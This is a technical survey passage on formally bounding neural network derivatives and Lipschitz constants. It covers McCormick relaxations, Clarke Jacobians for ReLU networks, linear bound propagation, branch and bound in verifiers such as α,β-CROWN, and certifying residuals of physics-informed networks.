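Differentiating a plain feedforward network takes only the chain rule. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, also require the product and quotient rules. Their attention layers multiply activations by each other to get scores s₁, s₂, …, use the softmax function to turn these into weights pᵢ = exp(sᵢ)/Σexp(sₖ), and multiply the weights by further activations. Layer normalization divides by a standard deviation.

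Multiplication and division are difficult to bound even without derivatives. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed the first verifier for transformers. They used one lower and one upper McCormick bound for each product, and split x/y into 1/y and a multiplication. They also removed the division from layer normalization, which tightened the bounds and left accuracy about the same. The bounds still loosened quickly with depth. For networks that classify Yelp reviews, they measured how far one word's vector could move with the answer guaranteed to stay the same. As a share of the distance to the nearest word that changes the answer, this averaged 48% for a one-layer network and 7% for a three-layer network.

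Softmax also shows when the quotient rule is the wrong expression to bound. For two scores s₁ and s₂ between −1 and 1, the derivative of p₁ with respect to s₁ has x₁ = y₁ = y₂ = exp(s₁) and x₂ = exp(s₁) + exp(s₂).

| Method | Range of ∂p₁/∂s₁ |
|---|---|
| Intervals, one operation at a time | [−13.15, 27.05] |
| Joint quotient rule, exact over its box | [−13.15, 3.45] |
| True range | [0.104, 0.250] |

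The joint bound removes most of the error at the upper end and none at the lower end. This bound is optimal for a box of four independent variables, but here three of the variables are the same number, and the fourth, x₂, also contains that number. It is better to treat softmax as one operation, whose derivative is p₁(1 − p₁). With two scores, this is the sigmoid's derivative at s₁ − s₂, so the straight-line bounds from earlier apply.

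### How many operations to group

Softmax and the Euler step are both cases for using larger groups. But Laurel and colleagues point out that the extreme values of a larger group are harder to find, because the optimization problem has more variables. They chose the three rules as a compromise. These rules cover most of the nonlinear operations in derivative programs, and each can be bounded by checking corners and solving equations in one variable.

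The affine argument helps to estimate the cost of a larger group. Every rule of differentiation is linear in the incoming derivatives, so a verifier can always set those to the ends of their ranges. The remaining difficulty depends on how the values enter:

- The derivative of a product of three factors is affine in each of its six variables, so 64 corners suffice.
- The derivative of x₁ raised to the power x₂ is x₁^x₂·(y₂·ln x₁ + x₂y₁/x₁). Fixing y₁ and y₂ leaves four problems in two variables each, which in general call for branch and bound or a solver. Laurel and colleagues leave this rule out.
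- A group that spans several layers contains many values that enter nonlinearly, and the search becomes as hard as the verification problem that it was meant to simplify.

There are also too many possible groups to design a transformer for each. In *Universal Synthesis of Differentiably Tunable Numerical Abstract Transformers*, Gomber, Banerjee and Singh (2025) count D·S^ℓ transformers for sequences of ℓ instructions, given S kinds of instruction and D abstract domains. They instead use a single algorithm for all blocks of code that compute polynomials of degree at most two under linear conditions. In one example, a loop starts with x = 30 and y = 10 and repeats x := x + y and y := 2y, which keeps x − y at 20. The abstract domain used here can store only limits on variables and on sums and differences of two variables. It cannot express x = 2y + 20, which holds after the first assignment,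 so analysing the assignments one at a time loses the relation x − y = 20, while analysing them as one block preserves it.

The product rule has degree two and fits their class, but the quotient rule and the chain rule for a sigmoid do not. For blocks in the class, the published version, *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation*, uses gradient steps to search its family of sound bounds and reaches the most precise results up to 3.2 times faster than existing methods.

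Software can also propose transformers for groups that no general algorithm covers. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025), a language model writes candidate transformers and a solver tries to prove them sound for every possible input description. The system accepts only the candidates proved sound, so the language model's errors can waste time but cannot make the analysis unsound.

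## ReLU networks, whose derivative jumps

The ReLU function, max(0, z), has derivative 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z. The derivative jumps at z = 0, so it does not exist there. The methods for the sigmoid used tangents to f′ or solved equations in f″. Neither works for ReLU, because f′ has no tangent at the jump and f″ is 0 everywhere else.

ReLU is otherwise simpler than the sigmoid. If a neuron's pre-activation range lies entirely on one side of 0, its derivative is a known constant, and multiplying by it doesn't loosen the bounds. We call a neuron undecided if its range contains both negative and positive values. The verifier can then only bound the derivative between 0 and 1, and it has to multiply this unknown number by the upstream gradient.

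### What replaces the derivative at a kink

The Clarke gradient, which Frank Clarke introduced in 1975, extends the derivative to functions with kinks. At a point x, it is the convex hull of all limits of the derivative along sequences that converge to x through points where the derivative exists. For ReLU at 0, the derivative's limit is 0 from the left and 1 from the right, so the Clarke gradient is the interval [0, 1]. The Clarke Jacobian is built the same way from Jacobian matrices. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that this construction works for every locally Lipschitz function, because such functions are differentiable almost everywhere.

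Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, prove that the local Lipschitz constant over an open region equals the largest norm of any Clarke Jacobian in it (strictly, the supremum). A verifier needs only one half of this, that the norm bounds the constant. For a single output, this half follows from Clarke's mean value theorem. For any two points x and y whose connecting segment lies in the region, some point on the segment has a vector v in its Clarke gradient with

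f(y) − f(x) = v · (y − x).

As with smooth networks, any upper bound on the sum of the absolute values of v's entries is therefore also an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant. With several outputs, the bound has to hold for every row of the Jacobian.

*LipBaB* (2021) points out that, for the Lipschitz constant, it is enough to consider inputs where the derivative exists. Kinks never raise the constant because a norm is convex, so its maximum over the convex hull of the limits of nearby derivatives is reached at one of those limits.

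A verifier still cannot treat kinks the way training software does. PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, picks the element of smallest norm when a convex function has no derivative, which for ReLU at 0 means 0. Jordan and Dimakis show what can go wrong with the function

I(x) = 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x).

This function equals x everywhere, so its derivative is 1, but PyTorch returns 2 at x = 0. A verifier with the same convention would report the range [2, 2] for that point and miss the true value. If it lets each ReLU derivative be anything in [0, 1], it gets 2 − [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [0, 2], which is loose but sound.

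The example is unusual because two neurons switch at the same input. Jordan and Dimakis define a condition called general position that rules out such coincidences. When it holds, applying the chain rule with every possible choice from [0, 1] gives exactly the Clarke Jacobian at each point. The condition holds for all weights except a set of measure zero.

The same paper shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the constant within a factor of d^(1−c), for any fixed c > 0, where d is the size of the network's description. This assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP. If so, any polynomial-time method must give very loose bounds on some networks.

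### A second graph for the Jacobian

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, turn the problem into one that existing verifiers can handle. Take a network with weight matrices W₁, …, Wₙ, and let Dᵢ be the diagonal matrix of ReLU derivatives in layer i. The chain rule gives

```
J_n = W_n
J_i = J_(i+1) · D_i · W_i      for i = n−1, …, 1
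```

and J₁ is the Jacobian with respect to the network's input. Shi and colleagues add these steps to the network's graph of operations as a backward graph, which ends in a node for the norm of J₁. The matrices Dᵢ connect the two graphs, because they depend on the pre-activations in the original one. The verifier then works in three stages:

1. It bounds every pre-activation in the usual way, which shows which neurons are on, off or undecided.
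2. It bounds the entries of Jₙ₋₁, then Jₙ₋₂, and so on. Each layer's linear bounds depend on the range of its upstream gradient.
3. It bounds the norm of J₁ by substituting linear bounds from J₁ back to Jₙ.

Since Jₙ is the constant matrix Wₙ, the last stage ends in a number and never reaches the network's input, which affects the result only through the first stage. The method therefore captures how gradients in one layer depend on the same gradients in the next, but not that an input that switches one neuron on may switch another off.

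### The product at an undecided neuron

Let J be the upstream gradient at an undecided neuron, with range [L, U]. Let d be the neuron's derivative, which can take any value in [0, 1]. If L ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ J·d ≤ J. If U ≤ 0, then J ≤ J·d ≤ 0. These bounds are already linear in J.

The remaining case is L < 0 < U. For a given J, the product can be anything between 0 and J, so

min(J, 0) ≤ J·d ≤ max(J, 0).

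The upper limit is itself a ReLU function of J. It is convex, so it lies below its chord, which runs from height 0 at J = L to height U at J = U. The lower limit is concave and lies above its chord, which runs from height L to height 0. Hence

L(U − J)/(U − L) ≤ J·d ≤ U(J − L)/(U − L).

For L = −1 and U = 3, this becomes

0.25J − 0.75 ≤ J·d ≤ 0.75J + 0.75.

A verifier that ignores the link to J has to use the constant interval [−1, 3] instead.

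| J | Possible values of J·d | Linear bounds | Constant interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | [−1, 0] | [−1, 0] | [−1, 3] |
| 0 | 0 | [−0.75, 0.75] | [−1, 3] |
| 1 | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 1.5] | [−1, 3] |
| 3 | [0, 3] | [0, 3] | [−1, 3] |

Over the whole range of J, the possible values cover an area of 5, the linear bounds enclose 8, and the constant interval encloses 16. The linear bounds enclose half the area of the constant interval for any L and U.

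The same lines follow from the McCormick bounds, which for this product include J·d ≥ L·d and J·d ≥ J + U·d − U. Weighting these two by U/(U − L) and −L/(U − L), which are 3/4 and 1/4 in the example, and adding them cancels d and leaves the lower line. The weights matter because, as Shi and colleagues note, the fixed McCormick pair from the 2020 transformer verifier would be about as loose here as constant bounds.

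McCormick bounds become exact if a solver also requires d to be 0 or 1. LipMIP, the exact method of Jordan and Dimakis, includes this requirement in a mixed-integer program, a linear optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. LipMIP's worst-case running time is exponential, and in practice it can handle only networks with up to tens of neurons.

**Optimality.** Shi and colleagues prove that their lower line is higher than any other sound lower line in J at every point strictly between L and U, and that their upper line is lower than any other sound upper line there. For the lower line, this follows from the values at the two ends. Any sound lower line is at most L at J = L, because d could be 1, and at most 0 at J = U, because d could be 0. Their line reaches both limits. Any other sound lower line is therefore lower at one or both ends and higher at neither, so it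 is lower everywhere in between. The published proof is longer and has a sign error in its last step, which states that L(J − L)/(U − L) is positive when it is negative, but the theorem is still correct.

It covers only lines in J, but the derivative d also depends on the pre-activation z, and a bound may use that. Suppose J lies in [1, 3] and z in [−1, 2]. Then J·d ≥ z/2, because z/2 is at most 0 when the neuron is off and J·d = 0, and at most 1 when the neuron is on and J·d = J ≥ 1. Averaged over the box, this plane has height 0.25, whereas the best lower line in J alone is 0. The plane also connects the bound to the network's input through z, which the backward graph does not do. When J can have either sign, no plane that uses z encloses less volume than the two lines above, though one might still help after substitution. The paper does not consider planes that use z.

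For other activation functions, if the derivative lies between a and b, with a ≥ 0, the lower line runs from bL at J = L to aU at J = U, and the upper line runs from aL to bU. When the sigmoid's derivative is between 0.1966 and 0.2500 and J is between −1 and 1, the lines are 0.2233J ± 0.0267, the same as the averaged McCormick bounds from earlier.

### From the Jacobian to its norm

For one output, the norm is the sum of the absolute entries of J₁. The absolute value is convex, so a chord bounds it from above:

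|J| ≤ |L| + (|U| − |L|)(J − L)/(U − L).

For L = −1 and U = 3, this is |J| ≤ 0.5J + 1.5, while a constant bound would be 3. If the entry's sign is known, the chord is exact. The verifier doesn't need a lower bound, because it only bounds the norm from above. With several outputs, it bounds each row separately and takes the largest result. The caption of the paper's illustration gives a slope of 1/3 for the range [−1, 1.5], but the formula gives 0.2, so an implementation should follow the formula.

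This norm suits linear bound propagation, which bounds entries one at a time. Shi and colleagues warn that the bounds may become much looser for other norms, such as the Euclidean one.

### RecurJac as a looser special case

The main earlier method of this kind is RecurJac, which Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, developed for any activation function whose derivative is never negative and has an upper limit. It also works from the output towards the input, and it treats each neuron according to the sign of the upstream gradient:

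- If the sign is known, RecurJac sets the activation's derivative to its smallest or largest value, whichever gives the more extreme result. It merges this number with the weights on either side, which leaves the Jacobian of a network with one layer fewer, and then applies the same procedure to that network.
- If the sign is unknown, RecurJac replaces the product with a constant interval. For an undecided ReLU this is [L, U].

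In the second case the bound no longer depends on J, so terms in J cannot cancel in later steps. Shi and colleagues prove that their method gives the same results as RecurJac if it uses these constant intervals and the same ranges for the activation derivatives. RecurJac also uses constants for most neurons that are definitely on, although their derivative is 1 and J·1 = J needs no approximation.

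A small network shows the effect. Let x range from −1 to 1:

```
a = relu(x)
b = relu(x + 0.5)
f = 3·relu(a − b + 0.3) − relu(a − b + 0.1)
```

All four neurons are undecided. Let d₁ and d₂ be the derivatives of the two ReLUs in the last line. The gradient that arrives at a is J_a = 3d₁ − d₂, which lies in [−1, 3], and the gradient that arrives at b is J_b = −J_a, which lies in [−3, 1]. The derivative of f is J_a times the derivative of the ReLU at a, plus J_b times the derivative of the ReLU at b.

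RecurJac adds the largest values, 3 and 1, and gets an upper limit of 4. To reach it, J_a would have to be 3 and −1 at the same time. The sloped lines give

(0.75J_a + 0.75) + (0.25J_b + 0.75) = 0.5J_a + 1.5 ≤ 3.

The lower limits are −4 and −3 in the same way.

| Method | Bound on the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| Product of the weight matrices' norms | 8 |
| RecurJac | 4 |
| Sloped lines, Shi and colleagues | 3 |
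| Exact | 3 |

The exact value is 3 because f has slope −3 for x between −0.4 and −0.2.

In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the sloped lines usually gave the tighter bound too, even without branch and bound. An exception was a two-layer network where the exact value was 15.42, RecurJac's bound was 15.45 and theirs was 16.00. The paper does not explain this, but RecurJac ran in its original code, so the two programs may have differed in more than the lines they used.

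Newer methods also depend on how many neurons are undecided. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes local Lipschitz bounds from a range for each activation's slope, and proves that narrower ranges never make its bound worse. For ReLU, tighter pre-activation bounds therefore help whenever they settle a neuron's sign. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025) estimates local constants from samples. This avoids relaxations, but according to the RecurJac paper, sampled values are usually too low and cannot certify a bound.

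### Perturbations with a single parameter

The methods described so far let every input vary separately, but sometimes only one quantity varies, such as the angle by which a camera image is rotated. *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians* (Laurel, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepJ, a tool for such cases. DeepJ runs forward-mode automatic differentiation on dual intervals, which pair a range for a variable's value with a range for its derivative.

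DeepJ covers more than neural networks. It accepts all four arithmetic operations, smooth functions such as tanh and the logarithm, and branches of the form "if f₀ > c then f₁, else f₂", which can express ReLU, absolute values, maxima and minima. If the range of f₀ determines whether the condition holds, DeepJ evaluates only the branch that applies. Otherwise it evaluates both and returns the smallest intervals that enclose both results. For a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, this makes the derivative [0, 1] times the incoming derivative.

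The tool's soundness theorem states that the resulting interval matrix contains the Clarke Jacobian at every point of the region. One condition is that f₁ and f₂ agree wherever f₀ = c, since otherwise the function may jump and have no Lipschitz constant. No algorithm can check this for every program, so the programmer has to ensure it.

The paper's main example is a change in image contrast. A parameter α between 0 and 0.1 turns a pixel of brightness 0.95 into

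max(0, min(1, (0.95 − 0.5α)/(1 − α))).

DeepJ computes the range [0.9, 1.05] for the quotient and [0.4, 0.62] for its derivative with respect to α. Because the quotient's range extends past 1, DeepJ has to allow for the minimum taking effect, so it widens the derivative's range to [0, 0.62]. The quotient actually rises from 0.95 to exactly 1 at α = 0.1, with a derivative between 0.45 and 0.56, so the minimum has no effect before that point. Because its bound on the quotient is imprecise, DeepJ allows for a kink that isn't there and can't prove that the pixel gets brighter throughout.

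The full Jacobian for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels would take 3,072 passes in forward mode, one per input, but the derivative with respect to α takes only one pass. The region is also smaller, because rotating an image traces a single curve through the space of images, while a box around that curve contains many images that no rotation produces.

A single parameter's range is also easy to subdivide. DeepJ can split it into 25 pieces and analyse each one separately, which gave much tighter bounds in the tests. Splitting every range this way would be impossible with thousands of inputs. Splitting can also save time, because evaluating both sides of every undecided branch takes exponential time in the worst case, and narrower ranges leave fewer branches undecided. On a network with more than 62,000 neurons, the analysis without splitting took a median of about 15 seconds per image for haze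 and contrast, and less than 1.4 minutes for rotation, over 100 images.

This generality comes with the dependency problem, which affects dual intervals as it does ordinary ones. For I(x) at x = 0, DeepJ's rules give the loose range [0, 2]. *Static analysis of differentiable programs* (Laurel, 2024) therefore presents DeepJ as providing generality and Pasado as providing precision.

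## Carrying derivative bounds through a whole network

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a smooth network is a product with one factor per layer. The earlier sections gave bounds for single factors and single multiplications. Combining these bounds layer by layer can still lose a lot of precision, even in a network of two neurons.

### Two factors that move in opposite directions

Let f(x) = tanh(1 − tanh(x)) for x between 0 and 1. Its derivative is −p·q, where

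```
q = tanh'(x)
p = tanh'(y)   with   y = 1 − tanh(x)
```

As x goes from 0 to 1, q falls from 1 to 0.420 and p rises from 0.420 to 0.945. Their product stays between about 0.397 and 0.599. Multiplying the two ranges, both of them exact, gives [0.176, 0.945] instead. This is the loss from correlation between layers described earlier: the upper limit combines p at x = 1 with q at x = 0. (Limits in this section are rounded to the nearest thousandth.)

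To keep the connection, the verifier expresses both factors as linear functions of x. For q, two parallel lines with the slope of the chord give

1 − 0.5801x ≤ q ≤ 1.0900 − 0.5800x.

For p, the verifier first needs lines in p's own pre-activation y, which lies between 0.238 and 1:

1.1075 − 0.6898y ≤ p ≤ 1.1324 − 0.6897y.

It then replaces y using lines for tanh, which place y between 0.9311 − 0.7865x and 1 − 0.7615x. Because the lines for p slope downward, the upper line for p needs the lower line for y, and the lower line for p needs the upper line for y. The result is

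0.4177 + 0.5252x ≤ p ≤ 0.4903 + 0.5425x.

The slopes for p and q now have opposite signs and can cancel. The McCormick bounds give two upper limits for the product, and substituting the upper lines makes each a function of x:

```
p·q ≤ 0.945q + 0.420p − 0.397  ≤  0.839 − 0.320x
p·q ≤ 0.420q + p − 0.420       ≤  0.528 + 0.299x
```

The first bound reaches 0.839 at x = 0, and the second reaches 0.827 at x = 1. Their average, 0.684 − 0.011x, never exceeds 0.684. The best weighted average puts a weight of 0.483 on the first bound and gives 0.678, the height at which the two lines cross.

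| Method | Bound on p·q |
|---|---|
| Ranges multiplied | [0.176, 0.945] |
| Lines in x, first product bound only | [0.396, 0.839] |
| Lines in x, weight 1/2 | [0.395, 0.684] |
| Lines in x, best weights | [0.396, 0.678] |
| Exact | [0.397, 0.599] |

Lines with weight 1/2 recover nearly all of the loss at the lower end and about three quarters of it at the upper end.

### The same steps in a network of any size

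Vertovec and colleagues turn this calculation into an algorithm. Let yᵢ be the pre-activations of layer i and Wᵢ its weight matrix. The Jacobian of the layer is Jᵢ = diag(σ′(yᵢ))·Wᵢ. The last layer has no activation function, so its Jacobian is its weight matrix. The algorithm starts with that matrix and works back towards the input, keeping a running product M, which at each layer i is the Jacobian of all later layers combined.

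1. **Bound the values.** An ordinary forward pass gives a range for every pre-activation, and from each range come two lines for σ and two for σ′.
2. **Bound the layer's own Jacobian.** The entry for neuron r and input k is σ′(yᵣ) times the fixed weight wᵣₖ. Multiplying the lines for σ′ by wᵣₖ bounds this entry, and a negative weight swaps the lower and upper lines.
3. **Rewrite the running product.** M has linear bounds in the next layer's pre-activations, which are weighted sums of σ(yᵢ). Replacing each σ by its lines makes the bounds on M linear in yᵢ.
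4. **Relax the multiplication.** Each entry of M·Jᵢ is a sum of products Mⱼᵣ·Jᵣₖ over the neurons r. For each product, mix the two McCormick lower bounds with weights η and 1 − η, where η is any number from 0 to 1. Do the same with the two upper bounds.
5. **Substitute and add.** Replace Mⱼᵣ and Jᵣₖ by their lines, choosing the lower or upper line by the sign of the coefficient. The sum is linear in yᵢ and becomes the new M.
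6. **Repeat down to the first layer.** There y₁ = W₁x + b₁ exactly, so the final bounds are linear in the input. Their extreme values over the region bound every entry of the Jacobian.

Step 3 needs the same sign check as the example. The formula in the paper's appendix omits this check and always pairs lower lines with lower lines and upper with upper, which is sound only if the lines for σ′ do not slope downward. In the example, that formula gives an upper bound of 0.705 on p at x = 0.5, where p is actually 0.759. The final upper bound on p·q, 0.650, happens to be valid because slack in the other steps offsets the error, so checking only the final bound would miss it.

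### The interval alternative

Vertovec and colleagues took their starting point from a simpler method. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, wanted to guarantee that a small change to an input cannot greatly change the gradient, which many tools use to explain a classifier's decision. They run both the forward and the backward pass on intervals. At each layer, the backward pass multiplies the interval for the upstream gradient by the interval for the local derivative. It computes the four products of their end points and keeps the smallest and the largest. (The printed recursion assigns the largest to the lower limit and the smallest to the upper, an evident slip.)

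This method gives [0.176, 0.945] for the two-layer example, but it is fast and flexible. According to Wicker and colleagues, it takes as much computation as four forward passes. Both the weights and the inputs may vary within intervals, and the bounds are differentiable, so the training objective can include them. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) uses the same arithmetic for this purpose. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) also uses the interval product, dividing a function's domain into cells and applying the interval chain rule in each.

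*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) takes an intermediate approach, using linear bounds for the values and intervals for the gradients. Tighter pre-activation ranges then give narrower ranges for σ′. This doesn't help in the two-layer example, because those ranges are already exact and all of the looseness comes from the multiplication.

### Choices that determine precision and cost

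**Intermediate ranges.** The algorithm uses pre-activation ranges to choose its lines, and it uses ranges for the entries of M and Jᵢ to relax their products. Loose ranges in either step loosen the derivative bounds. For example, [0, 1] is a valid range for p because tanh′ always lies within it. If the verifier uses that range in the product step but keeps the lines from the example, the upper limit with weight 1/2 rises from 0.684 to 0.778.

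According to Li and colleagues, separate backward passes from the hidden neurons give the tightest pre-activation ranges. These passes take a lot of computation because hidden neurons usually far outnumber outputs. Vertovec and colleagues instead propagate the region's corners through each layer's linear bounds and take the smallest and largest results.

Substituting backward from every layer to the input takes 1 + 2 + … + L layer steps in a network of L layers, so the number of steps grows with L². *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* avoids this with a hybrid method called ∂-CROWN. It bounds each layer's derivative in terms of that layer's pre-activations, then substitutes stored linear bounds that express those pre-activations in terms of the input. The number of steps then grows only with L. The individual bounds may be looser than with full backward substitution,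 but the time saved allows more splitting.

The paper compares the methods on a network trained to solve Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow with two inputs, time and position. The quantity to bound is the squared residual, which measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation and depends on its first and second derivatives. Each method had 10,000 seconds:

| Method | Splits completed | Upper bound on the squared residual |
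|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 5,000,000 | 2,780 |
| Linear bounds, fully backward | 19,000 | 178 |
| ∂-CROWN | 130,000 | 13.0 |

Intervals were by far the fastest per region but still came last. Storing linear functions of the input suits problems like this one, with few inputs, whereas an image classifier would need thousands of coefficients for every neuron.

Vertovec and colleagues fix the weight η at 1/2 in all experiments. They note that gradient descent could tune it, as α-CROWN tunes slopes. Each step would update the weights and then clip them to [0, 1]. Every weight in that range gives a sound bound, so the search could stop after any step.

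Slopes and weights also affect each other. In the two-layer example, replacing the parallel lines for tanh′ with the smallest-area lines from the section on straight-line bounds changes the upper limit as follows:

| Lines for tanh′ | Weight 1/2 | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 0.684 | 0.678 |
| Smallest area | 0.711 | 0.668 |

The smallest-area lines are worse with the fixed weight and better with a tuned one. A verifier that tunes only the lines or only the weight may therefore end up with the wrong lines.

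**Time and memory.** For a network with one output and n neurons per layer, the interval backward pass stores n intervals and does about n² multiplications per layer. The linear method stores a function of n pre-activations for each of the n entries of M, so it needs about n² numbers and n³ multiplications. With 256 neurons per layer, that is roughly 256 times as much arithmetic per region. Most of it is matrix products, which graphics processors handle well.

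### Branch and bound

When the bounds over the whole region are too loose, the verifier splits the region and tries again. It keeps a list of unproved pieces, takes a batch from the list, bounds the property on each piece, discards the pieces where the proof succeeds and splits the others. The proof is complete when the list is empty. One split of the two-layer example at x = 0.5 has this effect:

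| Method | Whole interval | Two halves |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges multiplied | [0.176, 0.945] | [0.319, 0.759] |
| Lines in x, weight 1/2 | [0.395, 0.684] | [0.390, 0.672] |
| Lines in x, best weights | [0.396, 0.678] | [0.391, 0.643] |

The weight matters more after the split. On the left half the best upper bound uses only the first McCormick bound, and on the right half only the second, so a fixed weight of 1/2 is no longer close to the best. The lower limit gets slightly worse because the new parallel lines for q fit less closely at x = 1. The verifier can avoid this loss by also keeping the old limit, since a bound for the whole interval holds on both halves.

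**Why smaller regions help.** For intervals, Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026), in *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*, use the rule

w(AB) ≤ ‖A‖·w(B) + ‖B‖·w(A),

where A and B are matrices of intervals, w is the width of a matrix's widest entry, and ‖·‖ is the largest row sum of absolute limits. Each term on the right contains one width. If halving the region halves w(A) and w(B), it also halves the bound on w(AB). Gründler and colleagues use such enclosures to bound integrals of a network's derivatives, and prove that the gap between their upper and lower bounds shrinks geometrically under repeated refinement.

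Linear bounds tighten faster than interval bounds as the region shrinks. The distance between a smooth curve and a well-chosen line shrinks with the square of the interval's width, and the slack in the McCormick bounds is at most proportional to the product of the two factors' widths. Halving the width of a small region therefore cuts both errors to about a quarter, while interval errors only halve.

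Splitting the input box becomes impractical with many inputs, because halving every side of a box with d inputs produces 2^d pieces. Shrinking the error by a factor of 100 everywhere takes about 100 parts per input with intervals and about 10 with linear bounds. With two inputs, that means about 10,000 pieces for intervals and 100 for linear bounds. With six inputs, it means about 10¹² and 10⁶. Linear bounds therefore allow more inputs before splitting becomes impractical, but the number of pieces still grows exponentially with d.

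In adaptive splitting, ∂-CROWN samples the function to estimate its true extremes, then splits the piece whose computed bound is furthest from that estimate. This can still be slow with only two inputs. For Burgers' equation, two million splits took more than three days on a laptop processor and reduced the bound on the squared residual to 0.103, compared with a largest value of 0.018 among a million sampled points. Two million splits for an equation about groundwater contamination took almost 28 days.

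The simplest rule for splitting the input region is to halve its longest side. Li and colleagues usually prefer to split the input with the largest |aᵢ|·(uᵢ − lᵢ), where aᵢ is its coefficient in the final linear bound and [lᵢ, uᵢ] is its range. This favours inputs that strongly affect the bound, though it does not always help. Vertovec and colleagues divide the region into simplices (triangles, in two dimensions) and halve the longest edge, because their control conditions depend on several inputs at once and boxes fit such conditions poorly. In their barrier-function tests, they examined between about 1,400 and 3 million regions.

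A verifier can also split the range of a hidden neuron's pre-activation, so that the number of inputs matters less. The natural place to split a ReLU is 0, because it is linear on each side. Smooth functions have no such point. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) choose the point that minimizes the total area between the bounding lines on both sides. Their method, GenBaB, computes good points in advance for many ranges and looks them up during verification.

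The choice of split point can matter a lot for derivatives. For the sigmoid derivative σ′ on [−1, 4], the smallest-area lines enclose an area of 0.356. Splitting at the midpoint, 1.5, reduces this to 0.250, while splitting at the peak, 0, reduces it to 0.162. In a derivative computation, the same pre-activation determines both σ and σ′, so one split tightens the bounds on both. GenBaB accounts for this by adding the areas for all functions that share an input.

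After the split, each branch has an extra condition, such as y ≤ s for the chosen neuron. The inputs that satisfy it rarely form a box, so the verifier includes the condition in the bound. Since y − s ≤ 0 on this branch, a lower bound on F + β(y − s) is also a lower bound on F for any β ≥ 0, and the verifier can search for the β that gives the tightest bound.

GenBaB chooses which neurons to split by estimating how much each split would improve the final bound, reusing linear bounds it already has. On one network with sine activations, it raised the share of verified robustness properties from 4% to 60%. The computation can still grow exponentially, since splitting k neurons in every combination gives 2^k branches. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that verifiers recompute bounds after each split to limit this growth.

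### What current tools support

α,β-CROWN is the most complete public tool for this task, and Li and colleagues document it in their 2026 tutorial. A user writes the property as a PyTorch model and inserts `JacobianOP` wherever the property contains a derivative. The tool's bounding library, auto_LiRPA, expands this operation into the gradient nodes described earlier. Supported operations include arithmetic, exponentials, trigonometric functions, tanh, sigmoid, GELU and softmax.

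The tool can prove or refute a property, return bounds, or minimize an expression. To check a property, it first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent. If it finds none, it computes bounds once over the whole region, and it starts branch and bound only if these are inconclusive. Some details matter for derivative bounds:

- The input region must be a box. A condition on a region of another shape has to become a statement such as "x is outside the region or the condition holds".
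- The model must return a single tensor, so a function and its derivative have to be joined into one output.
- By default, bound computation refines its result for up to 360 seconds. Limiting it to one iteration gives the plain linear bound, which is useful for comparing relaxations without the effect of splitting.
- The tool can return the coefficients of its linear bounds, which a user can then combine with a product bound of their own.

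For multiplication, the tutorial allows any mixture of the McCormick bounds but uses the first lower and first upper bound as its example. In the two-layer network, that upper bound gives 0.839, compared with 0.684 for the average, so anyone who relies on a tool for derivative bounds has reason to check how it relaxes products. Vertovec and colleagues have published separate code for their algorithm, with bounding lines for tanh, sigmoid, ReLU and leaky ReLU.

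*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), a recent addition to α,β-CROWN, addresses the time it takes to update intermediate ranges. The paper points out that existing verifiers usually compute these ranges once and keep them throughout the search, because recomputing them after every split takes too long. As the regions shrink, the fixed ranges become wider than necessary.

Their remedy uses linear bounds that the verifier already has. If a bound proves the property on part of the box, the verifier can shrink the box to fit the rest. Suppose the goal in the two-layer example is to show that p·q < 0.65. The bound 0.839 − 0.320x proves this for x above about 0.591, and 0.528 + 0.299x proves it for x below 0.408. Only the interval between these points remains. A second pass over that interval gives an upper limit below 0.62, which completes the proof without any split.

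With several inputs, a formula gives the smallest box containing the part of the input region where a single linear bound fails to prove the property. The verifier then evaluates its stored linear bounds for the hidden neurons over this smaller box. In an example by Zhou and colleagues, this took 0.3 seconds per region, while propagating bounds again took 10 seconds. A more precise version skips the box and tightens each neuron's range by solving a one-variable problem that uses the linear condition directly. Across their benchmarks, clipping reduced the number of regions by up to 96%.

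Joint bounds are not yet a standard part of such tools. Linear bound propagation relaxes a fixed library of single operations and chains the results, as Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) observe in *Closing the Loop*. They add a node that encloses a whole function of several variables between two linear functions. As in the method of Kern and colleagues, the slopes can be chosen freely and the verifier computes matching offsets. Their search can split either these nodes or the network's neurons. Akinwande and colleagues use the nodes for the equations of motion of a controlled system, but a joint bound on f′(x)·y has the same form and could be added to a verifier in the same way.

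## Second and higher derivatives

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) is a network u(t, x) trained to solve a differential equation. Burgers' equation, for example, requires

∂u/∂t + u·∂u/∂x − (0.01/π)·∂²u/∂x² = 0.

The network's residual is the value of the equation's left-hand side when the network is substituted for u. Training makes the residual small at sampled points, but to show that it is small everywhere, a verifier has to bound a second derivative. Sampling alone can miss large residuals. For a network that models groundwater contamination, *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* found a largest squared residual of 0.0011 among 10,000 sampled points and 21.09 among a million.

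Second derivatives also help with ordinary output bounds. Given a bound on how fast the slope can change, a verifier can bound the output over a whole region from the value and slope at a single point.

### Why the losses multiply

Take a network with two layers and one neuron in each:

```
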